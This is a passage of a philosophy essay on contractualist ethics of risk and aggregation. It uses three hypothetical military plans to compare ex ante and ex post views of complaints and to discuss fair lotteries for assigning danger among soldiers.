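But this rule has problems of its own. The rescuer should now save Bob and let Ann die because of Carl's sore throat, which Rüger accepts. Worse, if there are enough sore throats on Bob's side, the rescuer should save him even if that means letting two other people die. This would be a serious defect in war, where almost every plan leads to some deaths. When people would die under either plan, nobody has much more at stake than everyone on the other side, so a commander could accept an extra death to prevent enough sprained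 ankles.

### Horton's dilemma

The philosopher Joe Horton argues that every form of limited aggregation leads to one of two absurd results. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the argument with hospital wards. In the example, lost limbs and paralysis are serious enough to weigh against death, but lost fingers are not. Four lost limbs balance one death, and four lost fingers balance one case of paralysis.

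A hospital can treat only one of two wards. One has a dying man, and the other has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. The hospital chooses the dying man. Then 100 people facing paralysis join his ward, and five people who will each lose a limb join the other. The new patients add far more to the case for treating his ward, yet on some versions of the view the hospital should now treat the other one. The five lost limbs outweigh the death, and the 1,000 lost fingers then outweigh the 100 cases of paralysis. Rüger's rule has the same result, since it counts every harm once there are lost limbs to weigh against the death.

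Hart agrees that this would be devastating, but thinks a better matching rule avoids it. The hospital should first match the harms closest in seriousness, so the cases of paralysis cancel out the limbs. That leaves the death unmatched and the fingers irrelevant, so the hospital still saves the dying man.

Horton's other result is that winning groups can lose when they are combined with each other. Hart shows that no version of limited aggregation can escape it, because the same four groups can be paired in two ways:

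| Choice | Whom the hospital should treat |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | The 5 facing the loss of a limb |
| 100 cases of paralysis or 1,000 lost fingers | The 1,000 facing the loss of a finger |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | The dying man |
| 100 cases of paralysis or 5 lost limbs | The 100 facing paralysis |

Suppose one ward holds the patients facing death or paralysis, and the other holds those facing the loss of limbs or fingers. Whichever ward the hospital picks, each of the two groups in it will have lost one of these pairings.

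Hart thinks limited aggregationists can accept this. On the limited view, harms affect one another, because a death on one side can make harm to fingers on the other irrelevant, much as a football team of better players can lose to a team that plays better together. Horton objects that the right choice could then depend on whether a rescuer's arms are long enough to press two buttons at once. Hart replies that the rescuer's reach doesn't matter, because two decisions should be considered together only if making one restricts the other. By the same reasoning, a military staff could not change the right answer merely by writing two independent operations into one order.

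Horton has also argued that the view gives unacceptable verdicts when someone makes several decisions under risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk, and blames the argument's principles about choosing over time. Wu rejects these principles partly because they conflict with common intuitions about when people may favour themselves.

Hart's matching rule preserves the verdict about the squad and avoids the worst counterexamples, so limited aggregation seems defensible, if untidy. Anyone who finds it too untidy can add up all the complaints instead, but must accept that enough sprained ankles would justify the squad's deaths.

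### Lives against lives

These disputes matter much less when everyone stands to lose the same thing, because chains of harms, Tomlin's cases and Horton's wards all depend on harms of different sizes. When the only harms at stake are deaths, they are equally serious.

Suppose a complaint is measured by the death someone will suffer, and plan A is expected to kill 60 soldiers and plan B 40. In a strict pairwise comparison, one death ties with another, so the comparison gives the commander no reason to reject plan B. Under limited aggregation, all the deaths count, which favours plan B. On Scanlon's new argument, 40 deaths under one plan balance 40 under the other, leaving 20 more under plan A, so a commander who overrode the planner to adopt plan A might even wrong the soldiers who died as a result.

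The same arithmetic favours plan C, with 30 expected deaths, unless the townspeople's relation to the army gives their complaints a different standing. Scanlon's account allows this, because it makes relevance depend partly on people's relations to one another.

So the ban on adding up small harms counts much more clearly against sacrificing the squad to prevent ankle injuries than against plan B. The soldiers on the ridge have a stronger complaint than the others only if complaints are measured by risk. In that case, a strict pairwise comparison, 34 percentage points against 6, favours plan A.

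Even then, limited aggregation might not help the ridge company. By Voorhoeve's test, the 6 points are relevant if a soldier may refuse to take on an extra 6% risk of death to spare a stranger 34 points of risk. Most people would probably say he may. The commander could then add up the smaller complaints, and the total would favour plan B. The ridge company's objection to plan B would succeed only if complaints were measured by risk and the rule against adding up the others' complaints were stricter than Voorhoeve's.

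## Whether a complaint depends on the risk or on the outcome

Before the battle, each of the 100 soldiers on the ridge can object to the 40% risk of death that plan B gives them. Afterwards, about 40 of them will be dead and the rest will have lost nothing. Contractualists disagree about whether a commander has to justify the risk that all 100 ran or the deaths of the 40.

### The two views applied to the three plans

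The *ex ante view* measures a complaint by the risk a person bears when the commander decides. The *ex post view* measures it by the harm that someone will in fact suffer. Say that a plan gives a soldier a probability p of dying, that an alternative gives him a lower probability q, and that h is how bad it would be for him to die. Then

ex ante complaint = (p − q) × h

On the ex post view, a soldier who dies under the plan but would have lived under the alternative has a complaint of h, however small his risk was. The commander has to choose before the battle, when he can know that there will be such a soldier but not who it will be. On this view, that is enough for the complaint to count in full.

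A strict pairwise comparison favours the plan whose strongest complaint is weakest, though the number of people affected may break a tie. Since death is the only harm at stake, percentage points of risk can measure the strength of ex ante complaints.

| Choice | Strongest ex ante complaints | Ex ante verdict | Expected deaths | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 6 points against A, 34 against B | A | 60 or 40 | B |
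| A or C | 6 points against A, 0.6 against C | C | 60 or 30 | C |
| B or C | 40 points against B, 0.6 against C | C | 40 or 30 | C |
| All three | 6 against A, 40 against B, 0.6 against C | C, then A, then B | 60, 40 or 30 | C, then B, then A |

If a complaint depends on the risk rather than the outcome, a soldier's 6 points are too few to justify plan B but enough to justify plan C, because a townsperson has only 0.6 points at stake.

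On the ex post view, which judges complaints by the outcome, the choice depends on how many people die, because somebody is almost certain to die under every plan. The commander has only expected numbers to go by, and plan C has about a one in ten chance of killing at least as many people as plan B.

Both views put plan C first. They disagree only about whether plan A is better than plan B.

### Risks that are in everyone's interest

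The best-known defence of the ex ante view is by Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. In his main example, as Rüger (2018) describes it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and an independent 0.1% chance of dying.
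- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 children whose names the doctors already know.

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. A 0.1% risk of death under vaccine 2 gives a child a weaker complaint than a paralysed leg under vaccine 1, but under vaccine 3 each of the 1,000 named children can complain of certain death. On the ex post view, vaccine 1 is best because about 1,000 children die under either of the others.

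His argument starts with a single child, Ann. If a life in full health is worth 10 to her and a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, vaccine 1 is worth 8 and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. A doctor who cared only about Ann would give her vaccine 2. Adding a second child with the same prospects, or a million more, doesn't change this, because the children's interests do not conflict. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell every family that the choice was the best one for their child.

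The same reasoning applies to the 9,000 soldiers who could withdraw by a mountain track and sprain their ankles, or by an easy road. This time no squad stays behind, but everyone who takes the road has a 0.1% risk of death. If one death counts as much as 500 sprains, the road is the better choice for each soldier. On the ex ante view, the commander may choose the road, although he should expect nine deaths. On the ex post view, he may not, because the chance that all 9,000 survive is about one in 8,000 and no sprain compares with a death.

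Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that the ex post view rules out far too much. Almost any useful activity will kill somebody if enough people take part, and a person who knew in advance that he would be the one to die would veto it. John Broome called the result "moral gridlock", and Elizabeth Ashford raised a similar worry about the view's demands, which seem to threaten even aviation.

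The ex post view's verdict can also depend on who makes the decision. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, imagines that polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each of them an independent one in forty million risk of death. Across the state there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, so the ex post view forbids the chemical. In a county of 450,000 people the chance is only about 1%, and the view may allow it. If every local authority made its own decision, all of them could use the chemical that the state may not use, although each resident's risk would be the same. An army could likewise avoid the ex post view's prohibition by leaving a risky decision to its battalions.

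Defenders of the ex post view can reply that Ann's doctor is relying on ignorance. A guardian who knew everything would refuse vaccine 2 for the children it would fail. We know such children exist, even if we do not know who they are. Steuwer thinks this reply works when the child's fate is already determined by something like a gene, but not when it is still open.

The argument from Ann's case applies when one option is better for everybody in advance, but none of the three war plans is better for everybody than another. In *Risks and weak aggregation*, Walen (2020) argues that it was a mistake to look for one model of risk for all cases, and that the ex ante model suits cases where people's claims do not conflict. Under plans A and B, the ridge company's interests conflict with everyone else's, so Frick needs a further argument about people whose interests conflict from the start to support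 plan A.

Fried, a critic of contractualism, argues that when people know nothing special about their own risk, the ex ante view mostly favors whatever is best in total. It differs from simple addition when some people know that their expected harm is much greater than other people's, and she would welcome a rule that gave those people a veto. She thinks such cases are uncommon when bodily harm is at stake, but they are common in war because operation orders assign units to specific places.

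### Identified and statistical victims

An *identified victim* is a particular person we know is in danger. A *statistical victim* is whoever ends up harmed in a group where each member faces a risk. The 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 cannot help are identified victims, and those who die after receiving vaccine 2 are statistical victims.

In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones will die underground unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue Jones. Jones's certain death would clearly outweigh a reduction of 2 percentage points in one other miner's risk, and none of the 100 has a stronger complaint than that.

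Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, who defended the ex post view, thought this kind of reasoning goes wrong. In her example, retold by Suikkanen (2019) in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, 100 labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them will hit it. Only one villager can operate the mine detector, and she will catch pneumonia if she goes out. The injury from the mine is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it. Ex ante, each labourer's complaint is a tenth as strong as hers, so she may stay home. Reibetanz Moreau replied that we know one labourer will be badly hurt, and that not knowing which one is no reason to discount his injury.

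Otsuka defends a similar position. When forty million people each run a tiny risk and one of them is sure to die, the risks add up to a death that one person suffers. In the transmitter-room case, by contrast, nobody suffers the sum of the football viewers' disappointments. On this view, counting the death in full does not treat a crowd as a single sufferer.

Frick's view also becomes hard to accept as the numbers grow. If there were 1,000 other miners, an expected 20 of them would die if Jones were rescued. Frick concedes that the ex ante view then goes too far. He thinks that contractualism covers only part of what makes an act right, and that the effect on people's well-being can outweigh it. Rüger finds this too convenient, since a defender of the ex post view could appeal to the same principle whenever that view gave the wrong answer. Suikkanen counts Aaron James as another contractualist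 who accepts the ex ante view and tries to answer the objections to it. Scanlon started with the ex post view and later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

Rüger mainly objects that the ex ante view adds up different people's harms after all. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 made of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. He makes a rescuer choose between one shot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, and one shot at each of the thick boxes. The thick glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside, leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If the rescuer can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism protects her, because she would lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5.

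If the boxes are instead opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. For each hostage, the expected value is 9.62 with the single shot and 9.52 with the 25 shots. On the ex ante view, the rescuer should therefore let the villain kill somebody.

This depends on the number of hostages. With fewer than 20 thick boxes, the view would protect the person in the ordinary box. At 20, the others' losses of 0.5 each add up to that one person's loss of 10. Frick describes such results as "counting the numbers without aggregating", and he can point out that every hostage would choose the single shot for himself. This is a fair answer, but he cannot then claim that the view protects one person against small losses to many, because it protects only people who are known to be in a bad position.

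This problem could arise in practice if an AI planner recommended plan B without displaying which company it had assigned to the ridge. As far as the commander knew, plan B would be safer than plan A for every soldier, so the ex ante view would favour it. If he opened the file and saw the company's name, the same view would favour plan A. He could apparently remove a complaint by leaving the file closed. Frick can avoid that result because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would be impossible or too burdensome, and opening a file is neither.

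### Justifying every stage

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it could justify rules that look good to everyone in advance but later treat a few people terribly. For example, a rule might let doctors pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful, dangerous experiments. If the experiments led to enough new cures, everyone could expect to benefit from the rule.

Frick answers with what he calls the decomposition test. If a procedure consists of several acts, each act must be justifiable to everyone at the time someone carries it out. Choosing names at random may pass this test, but strapping down an unwilling patient fails it, because by then the patient has a great deal to lose and nothing to gain.

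Plan B fails the same test. A policy of sending one company to the ridge may be in every soldier's interest before anyone knows which company will go. But giving the order is a separate act, and by then the soldiers in the chosen company can object to their extra risk, even if the army picked the company by drawing lots.

Kamm reached a similar conclusion about ambulances, in a pair of cases that Fried discusses. A town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, because the rule improves everybody's chances. But the town must not rig the brakes so that a driver cannot stop for a pedestrian, even if stopping would mean that five patients die. By the time a driver needs to stop, running the risk can no longer be in the pedestrian's interest.

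Fried thinks this reasoning exaggerates the difference between a certain harm and a risk. If a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million and ten million people receive it, "a tiny risk" and "ten deaths" describe the same programme. Another objection to the test is that an army that followed it would have to give up a policy that lowered every soldier's risk.

Steuwer supports the test with a Second World War story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them flew with more bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could stay behind in safety. The death rate would fall from 75% to 50%, but the base rejected the idea.

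Steuwer then changes the story so that every pilot takes off and nobody knows which planes carry the bombs. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot now has a 50% risk of dying, which is lower than 75%. He thinks the plan is just as objectionable as before, and explains why by distinguishing *doomed* from *luckless* victims. A doomed victim's fate is already settled when the commander acts, even if nobody knows it. A luckless victim had a real chance of escaping. In Steuwer's version of the ex ante view, a doomed person has a full complaint against death, and a luckless person's complaint is only as strong as the risk.

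If stray shells under plan C land at random, each inhabitant of the town has a complaint of only 0.6 points. But the guns might instead have a fault that will drop their shells on one street and kill all 30 people who live there. If nobody knows which street it is, each of the 5,000 inhabitants still has a 0.6% risk as far as anyone can tell, and the expected number of deaths is still 30. Frick's measure therefore gives the same result as before, but on Steuwer's the people in that street have a complaint against certain death, and plan C falls from first place to last.

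A staff would probably struggle to use this distinction, since an officer seldom knows whether a fault in the gun or a gust of wind will make a shell stray. Rüger doubts that the kind of chance Steuwer needs exists, because what looks like chance may only be our ignorance of causes. Steuwer replies that we often know enough to say which kind of case a real one resembles more.

### Equal numbers of expected deaths

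Steuwer shows that the ex post view runs into trouble because it seems natural to treat two plans alike if they have the same number of expected deaths and put each person at the same risk. In one case, a roulette wheel will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In another, a gas has a one in forty million chance of killing them all. Both cases have one expected death, and each Californian faces the same risk in both.

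With the wheel, somebody is certain to die and has a full complaint. With the gas, even the person who fares worst has only a one in forty million chance of dying. Someone who holds the ex post view could object as strongly to the gas as to the wheel only by adding up forty million tiny complaints, which the view rules out in the case of the football viewers.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues on other grounds that contractualists should give up the idea of equal treatment. In one example, someone must either point a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected loss is a sixth of a life either way.

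Zameska calls the position of the person facing the gun a definite standpoint, because somebody certainly occupies it. Being in the box is an indefinite standpoint, because the box may be empty. Contractualism requires people to justify their acts to others who actually exist. If someone is in the box, the two complaints are equally strong and either choice is justifiable. If the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person to protect no one. Only destroying the box is sure to be justifiable, so a contractualist should destroy it.

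The argument is meant for the ex post view, and it gives limited support to favouring identified victims, since we can be sure that they exist. It does not help the commander choose between the three war plans, because all 6,000 people exist and somebody will almost certainly die under any of them.

The distinction would matter if a refugee might be sheltering in a warehouse. On Zameska's reasoning, a commander who had to choose between exposing a sentry to a one in six risk and shelling a warehouse with a one in six chance of having a refugee inside would have to shell the warehouse. Zameska admits that the reasoning seems to give the same answer when 100 people might be inside, and that some readers will take this as an objection to contractualism. The reasoning may also contain an earlier mistake. Even if the warehouse turned out to be empty, the commander could justify sparing it by telling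 the sentry that, for all anyone knew, somebody was inside. That seems a good justification, and the sentry is an actual person.

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes a case that challenges both views more strongly. One hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed. A rescuer who knows all of them by name can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800 lives in expectation, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 it will save nobody.

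The usual versions of both views favour the Texans. Ex ante, each Texan has 100 percentage points at stake and each New Yorker has a hundredth of a point. Ex post, probably nobody in New York will die, so even the complaint of whoever fares worst there is very weak. Francis thinks that the rescuer should protect the New Yorkers, and he assumes limited aggregation in arguing for it:

1. If a lottery were going to pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, a rescuer should save those 800 rather than one Californian who faces certain death.
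2. So a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is relevant to a certain death.
3. Whether one person's claim is relevant cannot depend on how many others have similar claims, or on whether they will all live or die together.
4. So each New Yorker's claim is still relevant when a single disaster threatens all of them.
5. Added together, the New Yorkers' claims amount to 800 expected deaths, which outweigh the Texans' 100.

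Steuwer seems willing to reject the first step because eight million people would each face only a small risk. Francis agrees that each person's risk is small, but replies that 800 people will die. The third step is his way of respecting the separateness of persons, and he also uses it against the ex post view.

Suppose a lottery has 100 million tickets, one of which is fatal, and a rescuer can either stop it or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. If one man holds 99 million of the tickets, the rescuer should surely stop the lottery. On the ex post view, the rescuer should also stop it if 99 million people hold one ticket each, because somebody will almost certainly die. Yet if Bill were the only person with a ticket, nobody would let the fingers break to spare him a one in 100 million risk of death. People impose larger risks than that on pedestrians when they drive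 someone to hospital. The ex post view therefore implies that Bill's complaint becomes strong because strangers hold tickets too.

Francis still has to explain how a small risk of death can count against certain death without excluding claims about broken fingers. He separates whether a claim is serious enough to count from how much it weighs, which theories of limited aggregation usually don't do. On his view, the first depends on the worst that could happen to the person, while the expected loss determines the claim's weight and whether it can exclude smaller claims. A New Yorker's claim therefore counts against a Texan's, but it weighs too little to exclude anyone's claim about a broken finger.

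One result is that enough migraines in Texas could outweigh the death of one Californian chosen at random, which Horton considers unacceptable. Francis replies that people already accept such trade-offs. He estimates very roughly that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should do without them.

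Francis's view does not help the ridge company, even though he measures complaints ex ante. Everyone in the three plans faces a risk of death, so every claim counts, and his rule ranks the plans by expected deaths, in the order C, B, A.

### What the ridge company and the town can claim

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He thinks we should look at outcomes, as the ex post view does, but add each person's complaint about risk to any complaint about harm. On this view, if Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, he can also complain about losing his life.

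Someone killed under any of the plans could then object both to the death and to the risk, which was 40% under plan B, 6% under plan A and 0.6% under plan C. All three complaints include death, so giving risk even a little weight would rank the plans C, A, B, as the ex ante view does. But Suikkanen would measure risk by how people generally fare under a principle, which would help plan B if every soldier were equally likely to go to the ridge. He also leaves open how much risk should weigh against harm, so his view is compatible with many verdicts but gives little support to any of them.

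The ridge company's objection therefore still requires that complaints depend at least partly on risk and that the other soldiers' smaller risks not be added up. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives a further reason to doubt this ban on adding up risks. He considers one man with a 50% risk of death and a crowd who each have a one in ten million risk. He thinks a sound theory should let the crowd's risks add up, so that more than five million people would outweigh the one man. By that standard, the other nine companies outweigh the company on the ridge.

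Even if the ban holds, it gives the town little protection. A strict ex ante comparison depends only on the largest individual complaint, so the size of the town makes no difference. If the town had 50,000 inhabitants, each with a 0.6% risk, plan C would have 300 expected deaths, five times as many as plan A. Plan C would still be preferable on this view, because a 0.6% risk is smaller than a 6% risk.

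The principle would protect the people of the town better if the danger were more concentrated. If the shells threatened only 60 of them, with a 50% risk each, the expected deaths would still be 30, but each of the 60 would have a complaint of 50 points, and plan C would come last. The principle can protect a small group at high risk, such as a company on a ridge or the residents of a street, but it leaves a large population exposed to a small risk.

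Repetition makes the problem worse. Lazar points out that people accept small risks to others for trivial benefits, such as driving to a shop for popcorn, although over enough journeys somebody is sure to die. He thinks a theory of risk should allow this. In his examples the risk falls on a large and changing population, whereas repeated operations near a front line endanger the same townspeople each time.

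If there were 100 operations like this one, each with a fresh force of 1,000 soldiers, the ex ante view would favour plan C every time, because 0.6 points is less than 6, and every order would pass Frick's test. By the end, each inhabitant would have had a 45% chance of being killed, more than a ridge soldier's risk under plan B. Under plan A, no soldier would have faced more than 6%. Applied to the whole series, the ex ante view would therefore favour plan A, even though plan A has 6,000 expected deaths and plan C has about 2,260. A planner that treats every operation as a new problem would never compare the plans over the whole series.

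In a single operation, neither view gives the commander a reason to reject plan C. If shelling the town wrongs its people, the reason must be something other than the size of their risk or the number of deaths, such as a duty of soldiers to accept danger to spare civilians.

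## Fair shares of danger among soldiers

Plans A and B both keep the danger within the force, so the choice between them depends partly on what soldiers can ask of one another. Under plan B the ridge company faces a 40% risk, which would fall to 6% if the other nine companies shared the danger. Its soldiers could object that the risk is too large, that the army picked them unfairly, that they have already done more than their share, or that somebody misled them. A company can have one of these objections without having the others. If it loses a fair draw, it has no objection to how the army picked it, but it still faces a 40% risk. A company whose officers told it that the risk was 10% has a grievance even if everybody comes back unhurt.

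### What soldiers have agreed to

Anyone who enlists agrees to obey lawful orders, and some of them will be dangerous, so a regular soldier cannot object to plan B merely because it might kill him. But he has not agreed to pointless danger. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) discusses the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, whoever gives an order should not expose the person carrying it out to a risk of death if safer means would achieve the goal just as well. The principle forbids sending 100 soldiers to a ridge that remotely operated guns could hold. It does not settle the choice between plans A and B, because the plan that is safer for the ridge company is more dangerous for 900 other people.

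Enlisting does not mean accepting an unfair choice of who is sent into danger. A soldier who signs up to take the same risks as everyone else has not agreed to take extra risks because a general dislikes his regiment.

A conscript did not agree to serve, so the army has to justify the risk to him without appealing to consent. It seems right to send regulars into danger before conscripts if the regulars accepted extra pay for extra danger. Otherwise the conscript's grievance is mainly against the state that called him up, and it isn't obvious why the regulars should bear more risk because of it. Conscription does strengthen his objection to being selected unfairly for dangerous tasks. During the Vietnam War the United States drafted men by drawing birthdays at random. An army that recruits this way would find it hard to justify assigning danger less fairly after the men have joined.

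Volunteering for a particular task changes more. Someone who knows the odds and could safely refuse, but volunteers anyway, gives up most of their objection to the size of the risk and to going in someone else's place. Letsou, Naeh and Segal cite the episode in the *Iliad* where nine Greek heroes offer to fight Hector, then draw lots, and Ajax is chosen. Ajax had accepted the duel before the draw, so he could hardly complain about the danger or about fighting in the others' place.

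In a real company, soldiers may volunteer because it is hard to refuse in front of their friends. An officer who keeps asking for volunteers will also keep getting the most conscientious soldiers, including some who have already done too much. And an order can be wrong even when the soldiers who carry it out are willing. Olsthoorn describes the Kaiten, a manned torpedo that the Japanese navy used in the Second World War. Its pilots were volunteers with no chance of survival, and the navy sacrificed them for a very small gain in accuracy.

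Consent does not justify deception, since people who do not know the odds have not agreed to them. Kirkland, in *Honor, Combat Ethics, and Military Culture*, gives the example of a company commander whose superior tells him to swap soldiers and equipment with other units on paper so that the company earns a top readiness rating. Senior officers may then send the company on a mission it is not fit for. An AI planner that relied on the false rating would make the same mistake, and the soldiers would have a complaint against whoever falsified it.

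Armies cannot tell soldiers everything. If a company is acting as a decoy, one captured soldier who knows this could ruin the operation. Soldiers could reasonably accept a rule that lets officers keep some things secret, but it is much harder to imagine them accepting one that lets officers lie about the odds to get volunteers.

### A draw among the ten companies

If the commander picks the ridge company by lot, each soldier has a one-in-ten chance of facing the 40% risk, which makes each soldier's risk before the draw 4%. That is the same risk they each faced when they had to agree on a policy without knowing who would go.

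| Plan | Each soldier's risk before any draw | Highest risk once everyone knows their place | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 6% | 60 |
| B, company picked by lot | 4% | 40% | 40 |
| B, company named from the start | 40% for 100 soldiers, zero for 900 | 40% | 40 |

Every soldier would prefer plan B with a draw to plan A, if asked beforehand. But the draw itself saves nobody, as plan B has 40 expected deaths with or without it. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case to object to a form of utilitarianism. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, John Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from three assumptions, one of which was that society should choose among risky options by their expected value, just as a rational individual would. On that assumption, if it is equally good to send any of the ten companies, a lottery among them is exactly as good as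 naming one, because the average of ten 40s is 40. Diamond thought this was wrong, because people rightly see the lottery as better when it is fairer.

The philosopher John Broome tried to explain why it is fairer. On his account, a person has a *claim* to something when others owe it to that person in particular, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Fairness in this sense depends only on how people fare relative to one another. If two patients have equal claims to the only available kidney, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but a terrible waste. A coin toss is the next fairest option because it gives both patients the same chance, although only one will get the kidney.

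Broome thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that a rescuer should still save the five because doing so does so much more good.

How this applies to the ridge depends on what soldiers have a claim to, and Piller notes that Broome's theory leaves such questions open. If they have a claim to equal protection during the battle, plan A satisfies it completely and plan B with a draw satisfies it only partly, so the commander must weigh some unfairness against 20 lives. If their claim is to survive, plan A is a lottery too. Under plan A, everybody has a 94% chance of living and about sixty die. Under plan B with a draw, everybody has a 96% chance and about forty die. Both plans share out the chances equally and the deaths unequally, so it is hard to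 see what makes plan A fairer. Since soldiers want protection mainly to survive, survival seems the better way to understand the claim, and this favours the draw.

### Once the lot has fallen

After the draw, one company faces a 40% risk. The risk was 4% an hour earlier, but that is no comfort to its soldiers. Frick's stage-by-stage test counts against sending them, because it requires an order to be justifiable to each person at the moment someone gives it.

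Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that anyone has a duty to hold lotteries. He imagines a rescuer who can save only one of two people and will either toss a coin or save the person whose name she wrote down earlier. One of the two who doesn't know whose name was written down has even odds either way, so he has no reason to give anything up for the coin toss. Treating the chance as a benefit on top of the prospect of survival would count the same thing twice. Henning also quotes Caspar Hare, who says that if he dies he is "not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living".

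Lotteries are also defended on the ground that they keep bad reasons out of a decision. Henning agrees, but argues that many other methods do too. A rescuer who can save only one of two people could save the one whose birthday comes next. That may give them very different odds, but it favours neither for a bad reason. A commander could likewise send the company whose captain has the next birthday, or perhaps just pick one.

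A better argument for holding the company to the draw is that soldiers can have the lower risk only if the army can enforce the result. If losers could always back out, any company that drew the ridge would demand plan A, as company 7 does. The army would end up with plan A every time, and each soldier's risk beforehand would be 6% instead of 4%. A soldier in company 7 who would gladly have stayed safe while company 3 went to the ridge also has weak grounds to object when his own company is chosen.

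Henning's criticism does not apply to this argument, which doesn't require the lost chance to be worth anything to the soldier now. But the soldier must have had a real part in the arrangement. The argument is strongest when the army announces the rule well in advance and puts every company in the draw, including those with well-connected officers. It is weaker for a conscript who hears about the draw only after losing it, because he never accepted the arrangement, even if it would have been in his interest.

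### The one-way missions

Anatol Rapoport's unverified story about the bomber base in the Pacific works as a thought experiment about how much a fair draw can justify. In the story, fliers had a 25% chance of surviving their full quota of missions. They could instead have drawn lots to send half of them to certain death, with twice the bombs and no fuel to get home, while the other half stayed behind.

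The draw would have doubled every flier's chance of survival, yet most people say they would refuse it. Some of their reasons cast doubt on the numbers. If the quota was 30 equally dangerous missions, a 25% chance of surviving them all means a risk of about 4.5% on each. Until the fifteenth mission, a flier who refused the draw would therefore be more likely to be alive than if he had accepted its 50% chance. In that time the war might end or the enemy might run short of fighters. He may also think he is a better pilot than most, or suspect that the air force will find new missions for the men it promised to excuse.

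Even if all this could be ruled out, many people would probably still refuse. One psychological explanation is that people will join a dangerous group venture as long as they do not know whether or when they will die. There is also a moral difference, because everyone on an ordinary mission, from the navigator to the rescuers, is trying to bring the crew home, while nobody is trying to bring home a crew sent without fuel to return. The losers also have far more reason to back out than the soldiers in company 7, since an ordinary tour would give them a 25% chance of surviving.

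None of this makes the draw unfair, because every flier has the same chance of losing. But the losers can object to the size of their risk, which has become a certainty. Plan B is easier to defend, because about sixty of the 100 soldiers will come back and the commander can still send them medics or covering fire. It is hard to say at what level of risk between 40% and 100% a fair draw stops being a good enough answer to the losers' objection.

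### Skill and earlier service

The draw made sense because any company could hold the ridge equally well. But suppose one of the ten companies has trained for mountain fighting and would lose 40% of its soldiers on the ridge, while any other company would lose 60%. A draw would then have 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 58 expected deaths, almost as many as plan A. Soldiers in the nine other companies would each face a 6% risk of death before the draw, the same as under plan A. Insisting on a draw would therefore give up nearly all of plan B's advantage.

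Broome discusses a similar case, which Veldhuijzen (2022) retells in *The Fairness of Lotteries*. A group must send one of its members on an important and dangerous mission. One member is more likely to succeed than the others, but no more likely to survive. Broome thinks her talent is a good reason to send her but doesn't weaken her claim to stay behind, because the others' lack of talent gives them no claim to safety. Sending her overrides her claim, which is unfair to her even if it is the right decision.

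The mountain company is in much the same position. The commander should probably send it, given the 18 lives at stake, and should admit that the company is facing extra danger because it is good at its job. An obvious way to make up for this is to send somebody else next time.

Keeping track of earlier service matters even when the army draws lots. Suppose the ridge needs holding twice, and the army brings every company back up to strength in between. If the second draw includes all ten companies, the same company has a one in ten chance of going again. A soldier who was in it from the start would then face a combined risk of 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Leaving the first company out of the second draw keeps every soldier's total risk at 40% or less.

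Someone who cared only about equal chances might put all ten companies back, since they all had the same odds in the first draw. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, holds that fairness in what people end up with takes priority over fairness in their chances, which seems to support leaving the first company out. Lazenby also gives past chances some weight. If a soldier has entered a draw for home leave and lost, that is some reason to give the next chance to a soldier who has never been in one.

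Piller reads Broome as recommending weighted lotteries only when claims are close in strength. If fairness would give two people chances of 51% and 49%, it would be quite unfair to reduce the second person's chance to zero. If the figures were 90% and 10%, satisfying the stronger claim outright may be fairer than holding a lottery that the weaker one could win. So a company that has just come down from the ridge should stay out of the draw, while one that has done an extra week of patrols might get only slightly better odds of being spared.

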